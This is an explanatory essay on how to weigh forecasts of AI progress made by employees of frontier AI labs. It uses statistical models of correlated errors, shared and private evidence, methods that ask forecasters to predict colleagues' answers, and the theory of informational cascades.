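# How many independent forecasts do the employees of one AI lab provide?

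## What lab employees know and why their agreement is hard to weigh

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Employees of these companies (or "labs") often say in public when they expect AI to reach some high level of ability, and many expect it soon. In July 2026, for example, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. The statement says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

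Suppose a hundred employees of one AI lab each say that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, is two years away. Their agreement is very strong evidence if they reached that forecast separately and from different facts, but if they all based it on the same demonstration, it gives an outsider only one piece of evidence. Most real cases fall somewhere between these two, and where they fall depends on what the employees know and why they agree.

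### Forecasts, evidence and errors

An *insider forecast* is a prediction about AI progress by someone who works at a company building frontier models. For example, in a comment on the July statement, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI, said frontier labs are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Zhao gave no date, so the comment is not much of a timeline. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September post about how its researchers use AI, comes closer because it gives a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, and an employee who expects the company to meet that target has a timeline.

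*Private evidence* is evidence that only one employee has seen, such as the logs of a failed training run that only one engineer has read. *Shared evidence* is evidence that all or most colleagues have seen, such as an internal demonstration or test result. In the September post, OpenAI described its usage measurements as consistent with an impression "many of us have internally" that AI agents are speeding up research. An OpenAI researcher who forecasts from those measurements is using shared evidence.

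Forecasters who share evidence can also share mistakes. If a demonstration goes unusually well and everyone who watched it brings their timeline forward, some by a month and some by a year, they make *correlated errors*. Such errors tend to go in the same direction, so averaging does not cancel them. A *shared bias* is an error of the same direction and size in everyone's forecast. If everyone at a lab judges progress by an internal test that runs six months ahead of what its models can do in real work, every forecast will be six months early, and averaging a thousand of them will not reduce the error.

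Such errors can also make forecasts too slow. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, said in a comment on the July statement that the speed of AI had kept surprising her even as she updated her predictions. Matthew Rahtz, also at Google, had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities and still called the recent pace a shock. If their colleagues had the same experience, the staff shared the error of expecting slower progress than occurred.

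### What staff can see

The most obvious advantage of working at a lab is using its models before anyone else does. The newsletter writer Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Sottiaux wrote that the model Astra, while still closed to most outsiders, had raised productivity so much that his colleagues moved some plans up by six months. This shows that staff had a reason to revise their expectations that the public did not yet have, but the six months is a change in a shipping schedule and doesn't measure how far ahead his knowledge was.

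Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drew up a list of facts that they think companies should report about the models they use in-house. It serves equally well as an inventory of what outsiders mostly lack:

- how internal models score on tests of AI research ability, and where they have pulled away from the public ones
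- what share of the company's computing for running models goes to internal ones
- how long agents work without a human steering them
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- how the safeguards held up when staff tried to break them
- how many employees have access, and how senior they are

Several of these are directly relevant to timelines. For instance, a shift of computing power and staff towards internal use can indicate how fast a company is automating its own research.

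Companies do publish some of this. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported a fourfold mean productivity uplift among staff using its Mythos Preview model. Productivity uplift is how much more work a person gets done with AI tools than without them. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Unlike outsiders, employees can check such averages against a day's work with the model.

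### What the access is worth

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, tries to estimate this advantage in months of foresight. He imagines choosing between a crystal ball that tells him everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now and a job at a frontier company, with all the private information that comes with it. The value of inside access is the *n* at which he would have no preference. His median guess is 2.5 months. The company staff he had asked gave a similar median, though he had asked only informally and wished that someone would run a proper survey.

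The number is small for several reasons. Competition pushes companies to release models soon after they finish training and testing them, so staff know about them only briefly before the public does. Companies also limit which employees know each secret. Shlegeris reckons that a technical employee has more than half, but not all, of the extra information that the chief executive has over an outside researcher like him. Employees also lack access to competitors' secrets, which may be the interesting ones. Finally, gossip spreads a good deal of information between companies, and Shlegeris often hears about one company from friends at another.

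Labs have still kept real secrets. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the long first stage of training, on a very large body of text) about seven months before releasing it. It kept quiet about o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, for about ten months. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI was also secretive at first about reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which rewards a model for good results after it has written out its reasoning. Inside information can also lengthen timelines, as in an example from Buck Shlegeris. He thinks OpenAI staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning for agents would not by itself bring massive gains.

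Insiders have also missed things in plain view. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was much better than most employees of American labs seem to have expected.

An advantage of 2.5 months is about a tenth of a two-year forecast. If the estimate is roughly right, an employee's two-year timeline is mostly a judgement about how to extend trends that a well-informed outsider can also see. Shlegeris talks to lab researchers all the time and hears the rumours, so an ordinary reader of the news is further behind than he is. He was also estimating the value of information for making AI go well, and he ranked knowledge of the companies' safety methods above knowledge of what their models can do. Somebody who cared only about timelines might arrive at a different figure.

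Readers who commented on *How useful is the information you get* disputed parts of the estimate. One wrote that people inside a lab work on an idea for years before the lab knows that it will succeed, which gives colleagues a much earlier signal than a finished model does. Another comment was that trade secrets flow far more between labs than from labs to the public. If so, employees of two rival labs share some of their evidence, and their forecasts are not fully independent. Another reader suggested that lab employees who are sure that they and their colleagues hold the secret to some capability may disregard outside research on it, which could give them a shared bias.

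Shlegeris expected competition to shrink the figure in the near term. If one company then pulled clearly ahead by using AI to speed up its own research, it would be under less pressure to release its models, and the gossip might stop. More progress would also happen in two months than does now.

There are signs that this has begun. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between the best internal and public models to grow by default, in both calendar time and ability. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) points out that releasing a model takes misuse filters, user interfaces, legal work and extra training for jobs like making slides,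 and that a lab needs little of that to use the model on its own research.

Researchers saw the incentive earlier. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. Competitive advantage came up as a reason in twelve interviews and scarce computing power in ten. Ten interviews also included the opposing argument that labs must keep releasing models because they need revenue and investors. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that sources at the two labs describe unreleased models as far more powerful than public ones, so 2.5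 months is probably too low a figure for the end of 2026.

### Four reasons why colleagues agree

A wider gap makes employees more worth listening to but also harder to check, so it matters a good deal why the hundred employees agree.

Lab employees may agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. If they all see a new model do in an afternoon what used to take a team a week, it is sensible for them to shorten their timelines.

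Lab employees may have copied one another's forecasts. For example, a new employee who hears three respected colleagues say "two years" might then say the same. In the extreme case, this becomes an informational cascade, in which people follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence.

Lab employees may feel pressure to agree. An employee who privately expects a ten-year wait has reasons to keep quiet at a company whose plans and share price are based on a two-year wait.

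Or employees may have held the view before the company hired them. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly describes the leaders of AI companies as "obviously selected to be bullish on AI".

To see how these differ as evidence, imagine that the forecast is wrong and transformative AI is really twenty years off. Would the hundred still agree on two? If they copy, they agree on whatever the first few speakers happened to think. Under pressure they agree on whatever the company rewards, and if hiring did the work, they agree on whatever the recruiters liked. In each case the outsider hears the same chorus whether the forecast is right or wrong, so the size of the chorus carries no information about which it is. Good evidence is different because it depends on the state of the technology. A model that cannot do the work will, most of the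 time, fail to do it in front of the staff. Only when evidence of this kind produces the agreement is the agreement itself a sign of accuracy. (Copied views can still be correct, if the people at the head of the queue had good evidence. The credit then belongs to them, and the followers add nothing to it.)

Even if lab employees have good evidence, the evidence they share should be counted only once. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) retells an example from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. President Obama is deciding whether to order the attack on Osama bin Laden, and each of ten advisers gives a 70% chance of success. If all ten rely on the same information, hearing 70% ten times is no better than hearing it once. But if they rely on different sources, such as satellite data, broken codes and human informants, the president should be well over 70% confident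 of success.

Suppose the president starts at even odds and the advisers' sources are independent. An adviser who reaches 70% has evidence that multiplies the odds by 7/3. Three such advisers raise the odds to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. Ten raise the probability past 99.9%. If all ten have read the same satellite image in the same way, the probability stays at 70%. Treating reports that rest on the same source as if they were independent is called *correlation neglect*. The statistical model in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) has the same two extremes, and any number of perfectly correlated experts are worth exactly one expert. For the cases in between, statisticians can calculate an effective number of forecasts, which is the number of independent forecasts whose average would be as accurate as the average of the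 correlated ones.

If a hundred employees study the same test result separately, their individual mistakes in reading it tend to average out, but a fault in the test itself remains because it affects all their readings.

Outsiders can't tell the four reasons apart, because all of them produce the same public record. For example, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic signed the July statement, as did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, along with many of the people who work for them. An employee further down the list may have signed after seeing internal results, because the boss had signed, or because they already held the view before taking the job. They all signed the same text, which was mainly a request to the government, and nobody had to forecast a date. The 1,171 signatures are therefore good evidence of wide support for the request but a poor measure of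 how many independent forecasts there are.

Disagreement between insiders and outsiders is just as ambiguous. Field and colleagues found that the academics they interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than the researchers at frontier labs. The lab researchers may have seen more evidence, or they may have absorbed the prevailing opinion at their labs, and the split by itself is consistent with both.

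The evidence that employees share can still be strong. 80,000 Hours judged that company leaders have been too optimistic over the longer record but among the most accurate about recent progress, and that they have the best view of the next generation of systems. OpenAI reports that its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If true, this is a substantial fact, and one honest employee is enough to convey it. A second employee who confirms it makes it less likely that the first was lying or confused. By the hundredth, very little doubt of that kind remains, but outsiders still don't know whether the tasks were a fair sample of research.

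## How to count forecasts that share evidence

Suppose again that a hundred employees of one lab each forecast the year transformative AI will arrive, and an outsider averages their answers. The likely error of the average depends on the size of one person's typical error and on how strongly colleagues' errors are correlated.

### The effective number of forecasts

A forecast's error is the forecast year minus the true year. Assume that each of *n* forecasters makes errors that average zero over many such questions and have the same variance σ² for everyone. The variance is the average squared error, so its square root σ is the size of a typical error in years. Assume also that any two forecasters' errors have correlation *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

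The error of the average is the sum of the *n* errors divided by *n*. The variance of that sum contains *n* terms of σ², one for each forecaster, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *r*σ², one for each ordered pair of different forecasters. Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², so

variance of the average = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] / *n*² = σ² [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

An average of *m* independent forecasts has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

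effective number of forecasts = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived this kind of equivalence and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". The bound follows from writing the variance of the average as σ²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]. Adding forecasters shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first, so the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*.

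| Correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A correlation of only 0.05 reduces a hundred forecasts to the equivalent of about seventeen independent ones, even though most people would call such forecasters independent. At 0.5, the first ten employees provide the equivalent of 1.8 independent forecasts, and the other ninety add less than 0.2. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, likewise say that one more correlated expert usually adds very little information.

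The effective number uses one member's forecast as its unit, so an outsider also needs to know how accurate that forecast is to judge how much to trust the group. Two independent forecasts that each miss by ten years are less useful than one that misses by a year.

### Adding more labs

An outsider might hope to escape the ceiling by polling several companies. Let three labs supply 100 people each, with a correlation of 0.5 between colleagues and 0.3 between employees of different labs, who read the same papers and hear some of the same gossip. Each of the 300 people has 99 colleagues and 200 counterparts elsewhere, so the variance of the average is

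σ² [1 + 99 × 0.5 + 200 × 0.3] / 300 = 0.368σ²

This gives an effective number of about 2.7. Adding 200 people from the second and third labs raised the count from 2.0 to 2.7. Ten people from ten different labs would also give 2.7, because their forecasts have a correlation of 0.3. The count stays below 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however many labs the outsider adds.

*Optimal Forecasting Groups* contains a similar result for groups that mix types of forecaster, where errors are more alike within a type than between types. It concludes that the most accurate type should be the majority in a small group, while the type whose members' errors are least alike should dominate a large group. So for a large panel, a scattered set of academics could be better than the staff of one lab, even if the staff are individually somewhat more accurate.

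All of these correlations are assumptions. Measuring *r* would require many past forecasts by the same people and their outcomes, and forecasts about transformative AI have no outcomes yet.

### What the correlation is for economists

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected economists' forecasts of American growth and inflation since 1968. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) repeatedly drew random groups of one to twenty of these forecasters and calculated the mean squared error of each group's average forecast. The error from averaging many forecasters was about 80% of a single forecaster's for growth and about 60% for inflation.

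In the formula, the share that remains as *n* grows is *r*, so the correlations are about 0.8 and 0.6. The ceilings are then about 1.25 and 1.7 independent forecasts. Diebold and colleagues found that five to ten forecasters were enough for most of the gain.

The results for growth and inflation suggest that these economists' forecasts are not independent, even though the economists don't see one another's answers before submitting their own. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, thought this separation made it reasonable to treat the forecasts as independent. But forecasters who don't confer still read the same statistics, and an unexpected recession makes all their growth forecasts too high at once.

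Among lab employees, *r* could be higher or lower than the 0.8 found for the economists. Lab employees attend the same meetings and talk about timelines, which could raise it. They also work on different projects, and each may know something that a field's public statistics would not contain, which could lower it. The time horizons differ too, since the economists were forecasting a few quarters ahead and AI timelines often run to years. The survey does show that high correlations occur among competent professionals with no common employer.

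### A bias that everyone shares

The derivation assumed that errors average zero. If everyone's forecast is also wrong by the same *b* years, the mean squared error of the average becomes

*b*² + σ² [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

The number of forecasters, *n*, appears only in the last term, so adding forecasters cannot remove the shared error *b*. In the most favourable case, the remaining errors are fully independent. If those errors have a typical size of four years and everyone is also three years too early, one person's forecast typically misses by 5 years, the average of a hundred forecasts by 3.03, and the average of a million by 3.00.

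For a single question, an outsider cannot distinguish a shared bias from a shared error that merely happened to fall in one direction this time. The difference appears over many questions. If a lab's staff had been three years early every time, the outsider could add three years to their next forecast, whereas an error that changes direction from one question to the next offers nothing to correct. (The figures for economists do not fully separate the two, since a constant bias would also survive averaging and would look like correlation.)

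### Similar opinions are not correlated errors

A hundred people who measure the same table with good tape measures will get nearly the same answer because their measurements are all close to the true length, not because they copied one another. The small errors that remain can be entirely independent.

Forecasters who disagree can also share most of their error. If three employees forecast 2030, 2035 and 2040 and the event happens in 2060, their forecasts differ by up to ten years, but all three are at least twenty years too early.

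In the equal-correlation model, the expected variance of the answers around their own average is σ²(1 − *r*). A survey can measure this product, but it cannot separate σ from *r*. Suppose the answers of a hundred employees have a standard deviation of four years. That spread could come from a typical error of 4.1 years and a correlation of 0.05, in which case the average will typically miss by one year. It could also come from a typical error of ten years and a correlation of 0.84, in which case the average will typically miss by about nine. The spread in a survey of AI staff therefore doesn't show, by itself, how accurate their average is likely to be.

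The same caution applies to published figures for agreement among experts. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages. The average correlation between two people's estimates was 0.60. Accurate forecasters' estimates rise and fall together because the truth does, so it would be a mistake to put 0.60 into the formula for the effective number, which needs the correlation of errors.

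Broomell and Budescu also built a model of why experts' estimates resemble each other. Each expert forms an estimate as a weighted average of several cues, such as medical tests or past stock prices, plus some random error. The correlation between cues had the most influence on this resemblance. If all of a lab's internal tests rise together, employees who rely on different tests will still reach similar forecasts. Random error made the estimates less alike, so a low correlation between forecasts can also be a sign of careless forecasters.

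The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. More disagreement does not necessarily make the average more accurate, because the individual errors and the variance do not vary independently. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) examined forecasts of American GDP from the same Philadelphia survey and found that a wider spread went with a larger error of the average, plausibly because a hard question increases both. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) used data from panels of experts whose answers could later be checked, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

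### How shared evidence produces the correlation

So far *r* has been a number from outside the model. It can also be derived from what employees know.

Suppose a lab's employees share one body of evidence, including the published record and internal test results. An estimate of the year transformative AI will arrive based only on this evidence has a standard error of 5 years, meaning it would typically be wrong by about 5 years. Each employee also has private evidence, such as experience with one project, which alone would give an estimate with a standard error of 10 years. All the errors are independent of one another, and none of the evidence is biased.

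The best way to combine two such pieces of evidence is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by the squared standard error. The shared evidence has precision 1/25, or 0.04, and the private evidence has precision 1/100, or 0.01. Each employee therefore puts weight 0.8 on the shared evidence and 0.2 on the private evidence.

The variance of one employee's forecast is 0.8² × 25 + 0.2² × 100 = 16 + 4 = 20, so the forecast typically misses by √20, or about 4.5 years. When the outsider averages a hundred forecasts, the private part of the variance falls from 4 to 0.04, but the shared part stays at 16 because every forecast contains the same error. The average typically misses by √16.04, or about 4.0 years, which is about half a year less than a single forecast.

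The correlation between two forecasts is the shared variance divided by the total variance, which in the example is 16/20, or 0.8. It equals the weight that each employee puts on the shared evidence, as long as employees weight shared and private evidence correctly. A correlation of 0.5 would mean that one employee's private evidence was as precise as all the shared evidence. At the example's correlation of 0.8, the hundred forecasts are worth only 1.25 independent ones.

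Suppose the outsider could see the evidence instead of the forecasts. The shared evidence has precision 0.04 and the hundred pieces of private evidence have precision 100 × 0.01 = 1, for a total of 1.04. An estimate based on all this evidence would have a standard error of 1/√1.04, or about 1.0 year. The outsider would need to average about 21 independent forecasts, each with a standard error of 4.5 years, to be that accurate.

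So the group knows much more than its average forecast reflects. The shared evidence has 80% of the weight in the average, but would have only about 4% if the employees pooled their evidence, because one body of evidence with a 5-year error adds little to a hundred separate observations. Each employee gave the right weight to what he or she knew, but averaging the forecasts counted the shared part a hundred times.

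The result is quite different if the shared evidence has a standard error of one year and the private evidence is unchanged. Each employee then puts 99% of the weight on the shared evidence, the correlation of errors is 0.99, and the hundred forecasts are worth 1.01 independent ones. Yet each forecast typically misses by only a year, so an effective number close to one doesn't mean the employees are bad forecasters.

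### Asking employees to predict their colleagues' answers

Outsiders usually cannot inspect the evidence, but they may be able to recover the private part of it by asking each employee for a forecast and a prediction of their colleagues' average forecast. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, call their version of this method pivoting.

Return to the lab with standard errors of 5 and 10 years. Let the shared evidence point to 2028 and the private evidence, averaged over everyone, to 2035. The mean forecast is

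0.8 × 2028 + 0.2 × 2035 = 2029.4

To predict a colleague's answer, an employee starts from the shared evidence, which the colleague has also seen. The employee has not seen the colleague's private evidence, and his or her best guess about where it points is simply his or her own forecast. The prediction is therefore 0.8 times the shared year plus 0.2 times the employee's own forecast. Averaged over all employees, that is

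0.8 × 2028 + 0.2 × 2029.4 = 2028.28

The mean prediction lies closer to 2028 than the mean forecast does, because people expect their colleagues to rely on what everyone knows and cannot foresee what the colleagues know separately. The gap of 1.12 years between the two means shows the direction in which the private evidence pulls. To find out how far it pulls, divide the gap by the weight on private evidence, 1.12/0.2 = 5.6, and add the result to the mean forecast. This gives 2035. Written as a single step, the calculation is

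6 × 2029.4 − 5 × 2028.28 = 2035

Hardly any of the employees would have named a year as late as 2035, because their forecasts have a mean of 2029.4 and a standard deviation of only two years, which puts 2035 almost three standard deviations out. Similarly, each of the president's ten advisers said 70%, but their separate sources together justified more than 99%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* argues more generally that an arithmetic mean of different predictions distorts the forecasters' information and is underconfident.

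The method's weakness is that its large multipliers also magnify errors. If the mean prediction of colleagues is off by half a year, the answer moves by two and a half years. People tend to answer in whole years, and if all the employees rounded 2028.28 to 2028, the result would be 2036.4.

In a large group, many of these errors cancel out. Suppose each employee's prediction of their colleagues' average forecast contains an additional random error of 3 years. With a hundred employees, the final estimate typically misses by 1.8 years, compared with 4.0 for the simple average. With five employees, it misses by about 8 years, twice the error of their simple average. Deliberate distortion would not cancel out. If ten of the hundred employees each predicted an average ten years too early, the mean prediction would fall by one year and the final estimate would rise by five years.

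The outsider must also know the weight on private evidence, assumed here to be 0.2. Someone who believed it was 0.1 would divide the gap by 0.1 and get 2040.6, while someone who believed it was 0.5 would get 2031.6. Rilling warns in *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) that underestimating this weight can cause especially large errors.

Bias in the private evidence is harder to deal with. Even if each employee watches AI on a different project, their private evidence will all suggest too late a year if those projects are all unusually difficult for AI. If the true year is 2030, the mean forecast of 2029.4 is nearly right, because only a fifth of the error in the private evidence carries into it, but the corrected estimate of 2035 is five years too late. The method assumes that errors in private evidence cancel across people. When they do not, it removes the shared evidence that was limiting their effect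 on the forecast.

### Tests on capitals, paintings and coins

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a version for yes-or-no questions. People answer a question and predict how others will answer it, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One of the questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most respondents said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. To see how the predictions help, suppose that 60% of people say yes when the answer is no, and that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital. People who know these two percentages but are unsure of the answer will predict a yes vote between them. The actual yes vote is 60%, below the prediction, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

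Asking people how confident they are cannot replace the second question. Prelec and colleagues proved that two problems can produce the same votes and confidence but have opposite correct answers.

The method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote on 490 questions, including questions about state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions, and the prices of artworks. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge.

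The artwork results show how shared knowledge can make a group less accurate than its members. An average art professional who saw a work worth $100,000 had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Every professional knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that fact once for each person. Prelec and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can fail, because the answer that best fits misleading evidence may be wrong.

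Palley and Soll studied numerical forecasts in an experiment with biased coins. Participants saw some flips of a coin, estimated how many heads would come up in 100 new flips, and guessed the average estimate of the others. In some conditions, everyone saw a shared sample of flips and a separate sample of their own, while in others only some people saw extra flips. Because Palley and Soll controlled which flips each person saw, they could compare the answers with the best possible ones.

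They also proposed a cautious rule, the minimal pivot, for when nobody knows the weight on private evidence. It adds the gap between the two means to the mean forecast, which gives 2030.5 in the lab example. Rilling's neutral pivot adds twice the gap and gives 2031.6. Rilling proved that, in a large group with unbiased private evidence that differs from person to person, twice the gap is the largest fixed correction that never gives a greater expected squared error than the simple mean.

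He then compared the rules on data from several experiments. The figures below are root mean squared errors, so lower is better, and each row has its own units.

| Task | Simple mean | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has separate extra flips | 7.53 | 5.34 | 5.29 |
| Coins, some people have separate extra flips | 12.77 | 10.74 | 9.36 |
| Coins, some people have the same extra flips | 9.30 | 8.53 | 8.54 |
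| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
| Basketball, round of 16 | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.423 |
| Basketball, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

The neutral pivot reduced the error by 30% when everyone had separate extra flips, but by only 8% when some people had the same extra flips. The second case resembles a lab where a core team has seen a result that the other employees have not. That result is private to the team, but it is still one observation, so asking more team members does not average out its error.

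Basketball is the only task in the table that required people to predict a real future event, and the method's improvement there was 3% in one round and under 1% in the other. These results give little reason to expect much from the method on AI timelines, where the event is years away and has no close precedent.

In additional analyses of their coin experiment, Palley and Soll found that participants' estimates and their guesses about others' estimates both drifted towards 50 heads, possibly because some participants already believed that coins are fair. The minimal pivot helped most with nearly fair coins and least with very lopsided ones. Lab employees may also have beliefs from before they saw any of the lab's evidence, and an outsider who models only that evidence will then misread both their estimates and their guesses about others' estimates.

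### When the average still beats one employee

The average is still no worse than the forecast of a colleague picked at random. As long as *r* is below 1, the factor *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* is below 1 for any group of two or more, and a shared bias affects the individual and the average equally. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) studied more general cases, in which people differ in bias and accuracy, and found that a crowd usually beats an individual even if its judgements are biased and correlated. A simple average can lose to a chosen individual if the listener can pick better individuals more often than chance would, but some weighted average chosen in advance will still do better than picking an individual this way.

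Averaging forecasts may improve accuracy only slightly, however. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari examined 15,455 sets of economic forecasts and found that the average of each set missed by about 20%, compared with 22% for a randomly chosen forecaster. The average was more accurate than most of the participants in 67% of cases.

The group's advantage is so small that one employee with moderately better evidence can match it. In the example with standard errors of 5 and 10 years, the average of a hundred employees typically misses by 4.0 years. An employee whose private evidence has a standard error of 6.7 years instead of 10 would do as well alone. A research lead who sees results from many projects might have such evidence, and an outsider who could identify such a person would lose little accuracy by ignoring everyone else. But identifying one is hard, since a senior title does not guarantee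 better evidence.

If the outsider can add a forecast, it should come from someone whose errors differ from those of the lab's employees. Broomell and Budescu describe the psychologist Robin Hogarth's result that experts who lower a group's average correlation can improve its forecast more than the experts with the best individual records. For example, suppose a forecaster outside the lab typically misses by 5 years, more than any of the employees, and has errors with a correlation of 0.3 with those of the lab's average. Giving this forecast the same weight as the lab's average reduces the typical error from 4.0 years to 3.6, nearly as much as going from one employee to a hundred did.

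## How people come to follow earlier choices: the theory of informational cascades

At the lab in the last section, with standard errors of 5 and 10 years, every employee's forecast still contained some private evidence, which an outsider could average or try to recover. But when employees hear colleagues' views before giving their own, their forecasts can stop reflecting their private evidence. Economists showed in 1992 that this can happen even if everyone is rational and honest and has no wish to conform.

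### A queue for two restaurants

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Before anyone receives any private information, A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person then gets a private signal about which is better, and all the signals are equally reliable. Suppose 99 signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first.

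The first person goes to A. The second person infers that her signal favoured A, which cancels his own signal for B. That leaves only the original 51% chance that A is better, so he goes to A too. He would have done so whatever his signal was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision he did. All 100 end up at A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

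If the second person had followed his own signal, the third would have known of one signal for each restaurant, added her own, and gone to B, and so would everyone behind her. The second person's decision to ignore his signal therefore harmed the people behind him, an effect Banerjee calls a "herd externality".

### The model with numbers

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, developed a version that makes the probabilities easy to calculate. To apply it to a lab, suppose that employees say in turn whether transformative AI will arrive by 2030, under these assumptions:

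- Each employee has a private signal that is right two times in three, and one person's signal is no more likely to be wrong because another's is.
- They speak in a fixed order, and each hears all the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.
- They can only answer yes or no.
- They start from even odds, update by Bayes' rule, want to be right, and toss a coin if the evidence is balanced.

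Under Bayes' rule, a signal for yes doubles the odds of yes and a signal for no halves them.

The first employee says whatever her signal indicates. If the second employee has the same signal, he agrees with her. If he has the opposite signal, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two employees both say yes. The third knows that the first signal was yes and that the second probably was. Two yeses have a probability of 5/9 if the true answer is yes and 2/9 if it is no, so they raise the odds of yes to 2.5 to 1. If her own signal is no, the odds fall only to 1.25 to 1, and she still says yes. Her answer no longer depends on her own signal, which Bikhchandani and colleagues call an *informational cascade*. The fourth employee learns nothing from her answer, so he is in the same position and also says yes.

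If the first two employees disagree, they must have had opposite signals. These cancel, and the third employee starts afresh.

To find how often the cascade is wrong, suppose that the true answer is yes. The first two employees both say yes with probability

2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9

and both say no with probability

1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9

In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, and the next two employees repeat the process. Right cascades therefore outnumber wrong ones 5 to 2, and the group settles on the wrong answer 2/7 (29%) of the time. An employee who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time, so hearing colleagues' answers helps only slightly. The majority view of 100 independent signals would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

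Cascades also start early. The chance that one has begun is 95% after four people and more than 99.9% after ten.

An outsider who hears a hundred employees in a row say yes should put the odds at 2.5 to 1, or 71%, the same as after the first two, because the later answers add no evidence. The hundred answers together provide about as much evidence as 1.3 private signals. An outsider who ignored the correlation and treated the answers as a hundred independent signals would double the odds a hundred times.

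Real queues can work like this. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, mentions patients who turned down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients on the waiting list had refused them.

### Why a little news can turn a large crowd

A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can end it. Suppose that after a hundred yeses, everyone at the lab sees a new test result that points to no and is right 60% of the time. The result is weaker evidence than any one employee's signal, but it lowers the odds of yes from 2.5 to about 1.67. An employee whose own signal points to no would then put the odds of yes at 0.83 and say no. Answers therefore depend on private evidence again, and if the next two employees both say no, a cascade of noes begins. Across all possible sequences of answers, the test result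 leads to a cascade of noes with probability 4/7 if the hundred yeses were wrong and 1/7 if they were right.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also calculated how occasional public news affects a long sequence of choices. With signals that are right 75% of the time, the chance of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth person is 81% without public news, 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and 98% with an average of ten.

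They describe a possible example of such a reversal in a New Mexico village, where 84 farmers could plant a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share who grew it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse.

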